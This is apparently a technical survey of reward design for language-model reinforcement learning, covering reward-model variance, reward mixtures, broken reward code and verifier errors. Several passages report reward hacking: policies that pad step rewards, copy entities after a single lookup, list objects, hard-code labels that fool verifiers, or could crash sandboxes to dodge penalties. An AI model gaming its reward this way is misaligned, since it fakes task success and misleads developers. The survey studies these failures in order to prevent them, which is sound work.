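A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. As Malik and colleagues report, Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that the variance of those scores on a policy's outputs also affects the results of reinforcement learning. If an accurate reward model gives those outputs nearly equal scores, the policy improves slowly.

Suppose a reward model ranks eight date-range functions correctly, but with scores from 0.500 to 0.507. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean gets advantages of at most 0.0035, so each update hardly changes the policy, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model can easily outweigh the reward. GRPO avoids this slow learning by also dividing by the standard deviation, but that magnifies any noise in the scores.

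Errors in the order also differ in how much damage they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. When outputs share no features, each output's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy writes broken functions worth 0 in 69% of attempts, mediocre ones worth 0.5 in 30%, and excellent ones worth 1 in 1%. The average reward is 0.16, and the growth rates are:

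- mediocre: 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102
- excellent: 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084

The mediocre function grows about twelve times as fast, so the policy learns it first. If the reward model wrongly gives mediocre functions a reward of 0, the average reward falls to 0.01 and only the excellent function has a positive growth rate (0.0099). This mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark that compares mediocre functions with broken ones, but it can help the policy. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can stall training for an arbitrarily long time.

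Versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm to a given policy usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was still weak in some cases. This implies that a single leaderboard score can't describe a reward model's quality, because the same error can harm one policy but not another.

### Where the labels run out

A reward model's central weakness is that training moves the policy away from the outputs that labellers compared. Suppose the labelled functions contained between zero and ten comments, and labellers tended to prefer those with more. The reward model may learn that comments are good without seeing a function with 60 of them. If the policy produces one, the reward model has to extrapolate, and may give it the highest score so far. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem, because the functions in the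 held-out pairs also have at most ten comments.

Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards have little effect if they apply only to outputs that the initial policy almost never produces. However, the maximum probability that the theorem allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the theorem may not cover a long run. These outputs also stop being rare once the policy has moved towards them.

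To stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, developers can collect new labels on the current policy's outputs, or search for outputs that fool the reward model and retrain it on them. They can also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, but this limits useful learning as well as exploitation.

**Ensembles.** Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and scored each output pessimistically. The models' scores tend to be close on outputs like those in the labelled data and to diverge where the models extrapolate. Five models might give an ordinary function 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, and a strange one 4.0, 0.2, 2.9, −0.5 and 3.4. The strange function has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.2, but if the reward is the lowest of the five scores, the ordinary function wins by 1.1 to −0.5. A milder alternative is to lower the average according to how much the scores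 differ. Zhang and colleagues report that both methods reduced overoptimisation. Five full models take five times the memory of one, so later work trained only small add-on layers for each member and shared the rest of the network. Pessimistic scoring also can't remove a bias that all members learned from the same labels, such as a preference for longer outputs.

**Weight averaging.** WARM fine-tunes several reward models independently and averages their parameters into one network, to make scores more robust to unfamiliar outputs and inconsistent labels. Scoring takes no more compute than with a single reward model. But the averaged network gives only one score, so it doesn't show where the original models' scores would have differed.

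**Gradient regularisation.** Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. If J is the policy's average reward and ∇J its gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters, training maximises:

J − γ‖∇J‖²

The weight γ sets how strongly training avoids regions where the score changes steeply. The idea is that actual quality seldom changes abruptly between similar outputs, so a sharp peak in the score, where a few odd symbols turn a poor answer into a top-rated one, is probably an error.

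Suppose the reward model's scores for two similar outputs differ by more than K, while their true rewards differ by at most a smaller amount, d. If the policy produces such pairs with probability P, the theory implies that the reward model's average loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least 2(σ(K) − σ(d))²P. With K = 2, d = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. Flatter regions contain fewer such pairs. However, the proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens.

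To estimate the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same rollouts. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating the rollouts.

Ackermann and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen 2.5 models trained to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and later judged how often each policy's answers beat reference answers:

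| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No protection | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Penalty for drifting from the initial model | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| The same penalty, with the reference model regularly replaced by the current policy | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation had the largest advantage when the reward model was inaccurate. With the most accurate reward model, regularly replacing the reference model worked slightly better. Gradient regularisation also helped when a weak model acted as the judge on GSM8K. The score of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose from 37.5% to 67.8% with gradient regularisation and to 55.5% with the drift penalty, but fell to 1.9% with neither.

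These are small models, and because GPT-4.1 Nano provides both the labels and the evaluation, any errors it makes consistently are hidden. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favour a reward error that is broad and flat. For example, if every longer answer scores a little higher, there is no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

### What an inspector can check

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rule-based checks from reward models by how they use human judgment. Rule-based checks rely on the answer or tests that people attach to each task, while a reward model is trained on people's judgments of past outputs and can then be reused to evaluate new ones.

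An inspector can work out what will pass a program's tests by reading them, but can't work out how a reward model will score an output by reading its parameters. The inspector can examine the labels and the instructions given to labellers, but these show only what the model learned from. Two networks trained on the same labels can give the same unusual output very different scores, such as 4.0 and −0.5.

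Most of the other checks are experiments. An inspector can add comments to a function without changing what it does and see whether the score rises, or compare accuracy across domains. Zhang and colleagues describe checks that suit GRPO better than overall accuracy. These checks compare a reward model with reference judgments on groups of rollouts and measure whether it ranks each group correctly, how often it gives an advantage the wrong sign, and whether the sizes of the advantages match. An inspector can repeat them on rollouts from the current policy if someone supplies new reference judgments.

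A generative reward model also provides written reasons, which make some errors easy to spot, such as praise for bullet points. But a sound explanation doesn't prove that the reasons it gives produced the verdict. The model's analysis may differ between runs, so an inspector may need several samples to reproduce a disputed reward. A scalar model gives the same output the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences.

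## Combining several rewards into one signal

No single form of reward measures everything a developer wants from a model, so most training runs combine several. Tests can show that a date-range function works but not that another programmer could maintain it, and a judge model that grades readability may miss a bug.

Developers also add rewards to prevent problems during training. *AgentGL* (2026), a method for training language models to search graphs of linked texts, sums three rewards. A format reward keeps the policy's output machine-readable, and an accuracy reward favors correct answers. A coverage reward gives credit once for each search tool the policy tries, so that the policy doesn't settle on a single tool too early.

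Rewarding only the final answer can fail badly. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by looking up facts in Freebase, a database of entities and the relations between them. When only the final answer earned reward, the model got all 3,531 test questions wrong, and none of its outputs followed the required format. Sun and Kazakov attribute this to how little reward the model earned early in training.

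*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* points out that every proxy a designer adds to the reward gives it another way to diverge from the task.

### Sums, gates, constraints and routing

Most mixtures are weighted sums:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Each r is one component, and each w is its weight. The weights set an exchange rate between components. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.2 for style, five points of style are worth one point of correctness.

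A gate makes one reward conditional on another. For example, a function might get credit for style only if it passes every test. *Step 3.5 Flash* also uses a gate, giving zero reward to any response with an invented citation.

A constraint limits one quantity while training raises another. Safe RLHF, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example, keeps helpfulness rewards separate from safety costs and balances them through constrained optimisation. In the textbook version of constrained optimisation, the developer sets a budget d for the average cost, and training maximises the average of:

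R − λ(C − d)

Here R is the reward, C the cost, and λ a weight that the algorithm adjusts. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The developer therefore chooses how much harm to tolerate instead of choosing λ directly.

Suppose a harmful answer has a helpfulness of 5 and a cost of 1, and a harmless answer has a helpfulness of 1.5 and no cost. With λ at 3, the harmful answer still scores higher, 2 to 1.5 (leaving out λd, which is the same for both). The harmless answer scores higher only once λ exceeds 3.5. The budget applies to the average, so a policy that meets a 2% budget may still give a harmful answer to one user in fifty.

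Routing sends each prompt to a reward that suits it, as when DeepSeek used programs to score mathematics and reward models to score helpfulness. GRPO makes routing easier because it compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so test results on one prompt and a judge's scores on another don't need a common scale. The main risk is sending a prompt to the wrong reward, such as a mathematics problem to a model that grades tone.

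### The scale problem

Suppose a date-range function earns 1 point for passing every test, plus 0.2 times a judge's style score, which ranges from 0 to 10. A broken but polished function with a style score of 9 earns 0 + 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A working but plain one with a style score of 3 earns 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, so training favours the broken function. Style can contribute up to 2 points and correctness only 1, even though the weight on style looks small.

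Dividing the style score by 10 before weighting it solves this problem, and so does a gate:

| Rule | Broken, style 9 | Working, style 3 | Working, style 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Weighted sum, style divided by 10 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Gate: no style credit unless every test passes | 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

With the rescaled score, style adds at most 0.2, so a broken function can never outscore a working one. But the difference between the two working functions shrinks from 1.2 to 0.12, so style will improve slowly in groups that also contain broken functions. If all eight functions in a group are broken, their scores differ only in style. GRPO then divides by the small standard deviation of the style scores and reinforces the most polished broken function at full strength.

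The gate avoids this by giving all eight broken functions a reward of 0, but the policy then learns nothing from that prompt. A gate also magnifies errors in the tests. A sensible function that fails a badly written test also loses its style reward, while a function that only stores the expected answers gets the full reward for both tests and style.

Another option is to standardise each component within the group before adding them. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) did this when using GRPO with two kinds of reward. If the group contained only the broken function with style 9 and the working one with style 3, correctness would give the working function +1 and the broken one −1, and style would do the reverse. Equal weights would produce a tie, while a weight of 0.2 on style would give the working function a total of 0.8 and the broken one −0.8. The drawback is that style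 scores of 6.0 and 6.1 would have the same effect as scores of 3 and 9.

### Components that did harm

After the answer-only reward failed, Sun and Kazakov tried several mixtures. One gave a weight of 0.25 to the answer, 0.50 to using a variety of lookup commands, and 0.25 to the share of lookups that returned an entity appearing word for word in the answer. This last part was supposed to encourage answers based on retrieved facts.

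The mixture worked for 250 steps. The share of questions that the policy answered correctly with a retrieved entity rose from 3.8% to 9.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 39.5%. By step 300, accuracy had fallen to zero and the average number of lookups per question had dropped from three to one. Sun and Kazakov think the policy had learned a shortcut, which was to make one lookup, copy an entity from the result and stop. This makes the share of useful lookups 100%. The collapse occurred with all four random seeds they tried.

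The total reward peaked at step 300, when none of the policy's answers were correct. Just before the collapse, the answer component averaged 0.41 and contributed only about 0.10 to the total. The total could therefore rise even if the policy lost all of that, as long as the combined contribution of the other two components increased by slightly more.

An earlier mixture, which rewarded any lookup that returned a result, had failed differently. The policy's output drifted out of the required format, and accuracy was close to zero by step 250. The same mixture remained stable for at least 400 steps when the penalty for drifting from a reference model was five times as strong, and the run with the retrieval reward started from the resulting policy. In smaller follow-up tests, Sun and Kazakov withheld the retrieval reward until the policy had made two different successful lookups. This prevented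 the collapse in three seeds for the full length of those runs (300 to 400 steps). *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. Its reward for following the right path through a database requires at least two different entities from that path and includes a penalty for repetition.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller effect when they trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their basic reward combined a score for answering or refusing appropriately with a score for word overlap with a reference answer. They then added a bonus for mentioning items from a prepared list of the image's contents and a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference.

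A larger model judged how often the trained models hacked the reward, for example by refusing harmless questions. The two added components raised this rate at all four model sizes, from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest model and from 11.9% to 14.1% for the largest. On 320 test questions, a 2.2-point increase is only about seven responses, but chance is a less likely explanation because the rate rose at every size.

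The formulas reward answers for listing objects. Suppose an answer to a harmless question has ten content words, four of them unsupported, and mentions none of the 19 items on the image's list. Adding ten one-word items from the list earns a bonus of 0.54. It also reduces the penalty for unsupported words from 0.64 to 0.32, because that penalty depends on the share of words that are unsupported. After a length penalty of 0.10, the reward is about 0.76 higher, although the answer is no better.

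Yao and colleagues also tried a judge model that looked at the image instead of matching words, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment used a different task (questions about charts), and the same model served as both the training judge and the evaluator.

### Adding up the steps of one answer

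Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step scores from a process reward model. For example, a wrong solution with five sound steps that score 0.6 each and a fatal error that scores −0.9 would total 2.1, while a correct solution with three steps that score 0.6 each would total 1.8. The policy can therefore offset an error by adding extra steps that score well.

Cheng and colleagues propose a method called PURE, which values a solution by its worst step. The wrong solution then gets −0.9 and the correct one 0.6. To implement this, they multiply the reward rᵢ of each step by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

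weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, the value they used, nearly all the weight in this example falls on the fatal error.

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25 when the rewards for its reasoning steps were summed. The policy learned to write preliminary thinking, which scored well, without solving the problem. By training step 80, its average on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When the minimum step reward was used instead of the sum, the average reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from a reward that only checked final answers.

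The minimum delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. At around step 270, the policy began to produce empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you.", which the process reward model scored highly. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by 0.6 points. On two other base models, the checks raised the five-benchmark average by 2 and 3 points, which is probably a better guide to the checks' value.

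### A mixture that helped

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RewardAgent, which combines routing with a weighted sum. It starts with the score from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. A language model then reads the prompt and decides which of two further checks to use. The factual check finds claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about them and scores each response. The instruction check writes and runs short Python programs to test requirements such as length. RewardAgent adds the results to ArmoRM's score, with every weight set to 1.

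On three benchmarks that require choosing the better of two responses, ArmoRM averaged 56.5% and GPT-4o mini 45.9% when each was used alone. RewardAgent, using GPT-4o mini for the router and both checks, averaged 72.5%. Replacing both checks with a direct score from GPT-4o mini lowered the average to about 57.7%, barely better than ArmoRM alone. The improvement therefore came from the procedure in each check rather than from adding a second model's judgment.

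Routing errors reduced the benefit. If RewardAgent had always chosen the right check, its accuracy would have been 2 to 4 points higher on each benchmark. A version built on small open models lost much more. On JudgeBench, a test of knowledge questions, it scored 52.9% with its own routing and 73.1% with perfect routing.

Peng and colleagues also used this weaker version to select preference pairs from the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter policy, then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The trained policy scored 58.2% on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 52.7% when ArmoRM selected the pairs. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, ArmoRM's pairs lowered the policy's score from 54.8% to 51.6%, while RewardAgent's pairs raised it slightly, to 55.3%. These results are encouraging, but DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit the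 reward than a long reinforcement learning run.

### What a mixture inherits from its parts

Including a reliable component in a weighted sum doesn't stop the policy from exploiting a weak one that it can raise separately. Suppose the reward combines test results with a judge's style score. If the policy can raise the style score without changing any test result, it gains the full weighted increase, however good the tests are. The tests discourage an exploit only if it lowers the weighted test reward by more than it raises the weighted style reward. When Cheng and colleagues added answer checks to summed step rewards, training still collapsed at step 25.

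A cap on one reward can limit how much a policy gains by exploiting it. *KG-Hopper* (2026), which trains models to query a database, caps the reward for queries so that the policy doesn't make them only to collect reward. If the cap is lower than the reward for a right answer, the policy can't make up for a wrong answer with queries alone. It may still make just enough pointless queries to reach the cap.

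A gate protects more, because an output that fails the check gets no credit from the weak component. But the weak component is still just as easy to exploit among outputs that pass, some of which may be wrong. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which doubled the weight of the process reward, training collapsed at step 365 after the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check accepted. The process reward model didn't detect the repetition either, because its training data contained no such examples. Giving zero reward to solutions that a program flagged as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the program didn't detect.

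When each prompt is routed to its own reward, a reliable reward for one kind of prompt doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward for another. For example, a policy whose mathematics answers are scored by reliable tests can still exploit the reward model that scores its condolence letters.

Evidence about individual components only partly carries over to the combined reward. If every component lies within known bounds, so does their weighted sum. Execution gets less reliable as the number of components grows. If four components each return a usable number 99% of the time and fail independently, all four do so about 96% of the time. Semantic validity doesn't carry over. In the scale example, the total would rank a broken function above a working one even if the tests and the judge were both perfectly accurate. A successful training run with one component also doesn't show what will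 happen when a second is added, so developers have to test the total reward as well as its parts.

Potential-based shaping is a partial exception, because under its assumptions the added term doesn't change which policies are best. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) points out that this holds even if the term comes from incorrect knowledge, whereas a hard constraint based on the same knowledge can forbid actions that the best policy needs.

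## Checking that the reward parses and runs

Even a reward that measures the right thing can fail to run, for example because the code refers to a variable that doesn't exist or the machine running the tests crashes. The training algorithm still needs a number for every rollout, and if the software substitutes 0, GRPO treats that rollout as a wrong answer.

### Checks for each form

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. An engineer can inspect the reward without running it, then run it on a few stored outputs, and finally run it under the load of real training.

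| Form | Does it parse? | Does it return a usable number? |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The syntax is legal, and every variable, type and function exists | It finishes in time on empty, ordinary and very long outputs, and the reference solution passes |
| Judge or rubric | The reply contains every grade, each within its allowed range | The judge service answers under load, and retries work |
| Preference labels | Every record has a prompt, two different outputs and an allowed verdict | The training loss is finite for every pair |
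| Reward model | The input has the layout used in training and fits the length limit | Every output gets one finite score |

*Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a system in which a language model writes rewards for Minecraft, checks the reward code in two stages. Before the code runs, a second language model reviews it for problems such as misunderstood data types. If the code later crashes in the game, the system returns Python's error message to the model that wrote it. The second stage is necessary because some errors appear only in certain states. For example, code that reads the first item in the player's inventory crashes only when the inventory is empty.

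Engineers can write a schema for a judge's replies, a machine-readable description of the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may take. For the date-range rubric, the schema would require five grades between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge gives full marks on four items but omits the grade for correct merging, which is worth 4 of the 10 points. Counting the missing grade as 0 gives a reward of 0.6, while leaving the item out of the average gives 1.0. Either reward would rest on a guess about the missing grade, so the program should ask the judge again. Without a schema, a program that takes the first number in the reply could read the error message "503 Service Unavailable" as a grade of 503.

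Errors in a file of preference labels are easy to miss. If the loading code treats every record not marked "A" as a vote for B, all ties and blank records become votes for B.

An ordinary reward formula can produce an undefined number. If a test runner finds no tests, the share of tests passed is 0 divided by 0, which many numerical libraries record as NaN, or "not a number". A single NaN reward makes the group's mean NaN, which makes all eight advantages NaN.

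Damage from an extreme reward is harder to notice than damage from a NaN. Suppose a group has three failures with reward 0, four successes with reward 1, and one rollout that a faulty formula scores at 1,000. That rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the successes get −0.377 and the failures get −0.380. The update therefore discourages correct functions almost as strongly as broken ones. Checking that every reward lies between 0 and 1 would catch both the NaN and the 1,000.

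### How often generated reward code fails

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) measured how often generated reward programs failed to run on 12 simulated robot tasks. Programs from Text2Reward, which has the model write the whole function, failed 48% of the time with a GPT-4 model from late 2023. Programs from Eureka, which generates many candidates and revises the best, failed 17% of the time, and those from CARD, the paper's own system, failed 12% of the time. Both averages include versions that the model revised after feedback. Language to Rewards had the lowest rate, 6%, because the model only sets coefficients for terms that engineers already wrote. Undefined variables and departures from the required template were common causes of failure.

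Sapora and colleagues point out that early systems needed repeated prompting and fault tolerance for this reason. Newer models do better, but they still write programs that crash. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested 450 construction-safety scripts written by three frontier models, and 66 of them crashed. These scripts were general code rather than rewards.

Running the reward on the reference solution is a stricter test than running it on a made-up input, because the reward must also accept a known right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards, describes a case in which language models wrote extra tests to repair weak test suites. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference patch.

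A crash on the first run does little harm. If attempts to write a reward program fail independently 48% of the time, four attempts will all fail only about 5% of the time. Crashes do more harm when the training code hides them. Engineers may have the code return a reward of 0 after any error so that one strange output doesn't stop the run. If the reward program then crashes on every output, all outputs in each group get the same reward and the policy learns nothing. The average reward stays at 0, just as it would if the task were too hard. When this happens, Verma advises first checking the variation in reward within groups, the answer extractor and the format reward.

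### Right answers in the wrong format

Mathematics checkers usually run without trouble but can fail to recognise a right answer in unexpected notation. Examples in *TinyV* (2025) include "f(x)=2x" where the reference has extra spaces, and "∞" where it has "+∞". In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. Out of 500 answers to MATH problems, it wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. Some of the 500 were wrong, so it rejected more than 10.4% of the right answers.

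The rate depends on both the checker and the problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured how many correct answers two common checkers recognised on samples from four datasets. The shares they rejected were:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% |

A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures counted against one configuration. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

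Answer extraction can cause errors too. A reasoning model may write several intermediate results, so the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends extracting the answer after the reasoning. It also warns that parsing the reference answer can alter the expression. A quick test is to submit each reference answer as if the policy had written it and check that it gets full reward.

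Outside mathematics, the problem is worse. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers from many fields that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them. The checker did worst on lists and free text, but it also rejected multiple-choice answers when the policy wrote out the option instead of its letter. A trained verifier model accepted 78.7%. Gemini may have approved some wrong answers, so these figures may somewhat overstate the checker's errors. Language models also make errors as checkers. On the 500 MATH answers, one wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

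If a checker rejects eight correct answers to one prompt, the policy learns nothing from them. If it accepts only one, because that answer happens to use the reference's notation, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training reinforces the notation rather than mathematical correctness. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting wrongful rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

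### When a timeout counts as a wrong answer

Suppose the policy writes eight correct date-range functions. Seven pass the tests, but the machine checking the eighth is overloaded, so the check times out and the training code records a 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The eighth function gets an advantage of about −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38. If the code had scored all eight correctly, the rewards would have been equal and the group would have produced no update. Instead, training discourages whatever distinguishes the eighth function from the others.

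The error is largest on prompts that the policy reliably solves, because the false failure is the only difference in reward within the group. In an evenly split group, the same timeout would change a correct function's advantage from +1 to −0.77. Even rare errors can affect a noticeable share of groups. If 1% of checks fail at random, about 8% of groups with eight correct rollouts will contain at least one false failure. At 5%, the share is 34%.

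Experiments by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, suggest that reward errors on individual rollouts are particularly harmful. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a unanimous group stays unanimous when all its rewards are reversed.

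Slow programs are often more likely to time out on a busy machine. The policy can then learn to avoid correct but slow solutions, even if the prompt didn't ask for speed.

Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, cause similar errors. A test may depend on today's date or the order the tests run in. If each of twelve tests wrongly fails 1% of the time and the reward requires all of them to pass, 11% of correct functions get 0. Running the tests repeatedly on the reference solution helps find flaky ones, but a test that fails one time in ten still has a 35% chance of passing all ten runs. A single run on the repaired repository, as in the SWE-Universe pipeline, would miss it 90% of the time.

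### A third outcome: not scored

To avoid these errors, a check can return "pass", "fail" or "not scored". It should return "fail" only if it ran properly and found the output wrong.

When a check returns "not scored", the system can retry it. If the retry also fails, the system can drop the rollout and compute the mean and standard deviation from the rest of the group. In the timeout example, the remaining seven rollouts all have the same reward, so there is no update. Replacing the 0 with a "neutral" reward of 0.5 wouldn't work, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and would still give the rollout an advantage of −2.65. The system has to set the rollout's advantage to zero instead.

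The training code also needs the reason when a check gives no verdict. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's platform for the sandboxes in which agents work and tests run. One installation of about 160 machines handles around 3 million sandboxes a day, so even rare faults can affect many rewards. DSec returns the output and exit status of each command. For its main sandbox types, it also monitors a communication channel and marks the sandbox as failed if the channel closes.

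A failing exit status usually means that the command ran and reported a problem, while a closed channel means that the check may never have finished. Failing exit statuses can also differ in meaning. For example, the Python test runner pytest exits with 1 when a test fails but with 5 when it finds no tests. The training code has to turn these signals into the three outcomes.

DSec is also designed to prevent failures, because an outage in a supporting service can corrupt the reward by making an agent fail its task. Services such as package mirrors run in several copies, and the network redirects traffic within seconds if one copy goes down. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the agent's work has run outside the GPU job that trains the model, so an interruption to that job doesn't end the rollout.

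*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) applies the distinction to training a 4-billion-parameter search agent. It attributes a failure to the environment if a tool times out, a server returns an error code such as 500 or 503, or response times shift abnormally. The system then removes the failed trajectory from the batch or gives it a neutral reward.

It also excludes failures caused by malformed output, such as a tool call with a missing bracket, because a penalty on the whole trajectory would discourage the sound reasoning before the mistake. This choice is more debatable, because the policy wrote the malformed call and excluding the trajectory removes any pressure to write a valid one. Some developers add a format reward instead.

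When the AgentCPM team removed the format filter, performance fell. The evidence for filtering out environment failures is weaker. The team reports that training collapsed rapidly when its infrastructure was unstable, but it doesn't show those results because the set-up differed from the final one.

Excluding failed checks can create an incentive to cause them. An unscored rollout has an advantage of zero, which is better than the negative advantage of a failed attempt, so a policy could crash its sandbox to avoid penalties on tasks it can't solve. Huang and colleagues report that agents have already caused such crashes by accident. One searched every file from the root directory and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. Another was supposed to attack a separate target machine but ran the attack commands in its own container.

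Developers can rerun a disputed check in a fresh sandbox. If the output crashes the check again while the reference solution runs normally, the output probably caused the crash and should fail. Developers can also track the share of unscored rollouts for each type of task. If long tasks time out most often, dropping the timed-out rollouts shifts training towards short tasks.

### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

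Passing all these checks proves only that the system can read the reward and that it returned usable numbers on the inputs tried, not that the numbers measure success. Suppose a language model writes a reward for lifting a cup and uses the second coordinate as the height, but the simulator stores height in the third. The program compiles, finishes quickly and returns sensible values, but it rewards the robot for pushing the cup sideways. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives misread axes as an example of errors that execution tests can't rule out. Another is a reward that treats the robot's local observations as the state of the whole environment.

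In programs written to solve coding problems, such errors are more common than crashes. *DHRCL* (2026), which describes a training method for coding models, sorted a trained model's programs by outcome across six benchmarks. Syntax errors, runtime errors and timeouts made up 13.6% of outcomes, while about 36% of the programs ran to the end and gave a wrong answer. A check for crashes and timeouts would have caught only about 27% of the faulty programs.

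Preference labels can also be wrong without causing an error. If someone swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns throughout a file, every record still parses and the loss stays finite. The reward model learns to prefer the worse outputs, but its held-out accuracy looks normal because the held-out labels are reversed too.

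## Checking that the reward agrees with the task

A label file with its columns swapped can pass every check on the code, because none of those checks depends on which output is better. To find the mistake, an engineer needs to score outputs whose quality they know independently of the reward and see whether the scores agree. This tests semantic validity and can be done before any training.

### Outputs of known quality

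For a pass-or-fail reward, the comparison gives a false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reward accepts, and a false negative rate, the share of right outputs that it rejects. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) applied this comparison to competitive programming problems with right and wrong solutions from users. They kept only problems whose tests had both rates below 10%. After this and two further filters, 4,903 problems remained.

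Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that a reward's error rate is close to zero. If a reward rejects all fifty faulty date-range functions that an engineer tries, its false positive rate could still be about 6%. The faulty functions should also resemble the mistakes a policy will make, few of which are obvious. One of the *Aletheia* test sets therefore uses wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of their tests.

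Comparing two outputs that differ in only one respect shows whether the reward responds to that difference. For example, an engineer can take a working function that merges date ranges and add a bug that makes it merge 1–9 March and 3–5 March into 1–5 March instead of 1–9 March. If the reward doesn't drop, it isn't checking ranges that lie inside other ranges. The reverse test changes only things that shouldn't affect the reward. Venkatkrishna and colleagues edited wrong programs to look better to a judge model and right programs to look worse, while keeping the wrong programs wrong and the right ones right.

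An engineer can also rewrite a right answer in an equivalent form, such as 6/8 for 3/4. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses such rewritings to test mathematics verifiers. Because the rewritten answer is still right, any rejection is a false negative. Nobody has to judge the answers, so a program can test every combination of answer, rewriting and verifier. The method counts crashes separately.

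Equivalent rewritings can't reveal false positives. To find those, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or running the verifier on many generated inputs before training. It also suggests comparing permissive and stricter versions of the verifier and inspecting the outputs on which they disagree. Any report of false positives needs to include the acceptance rate, because a verifier that rejects everything has no false positives.

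### Renaming the parts of a task

Some wrong outputs pass because they fit only the particular examples in the test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies this with logic puzzles about trains. The model receives descriptions of several trains and labels showing which ones go east, and has to write a rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But "train0 goes east" also reproduces the labels, so a verifier that checks only the labels accepts it.

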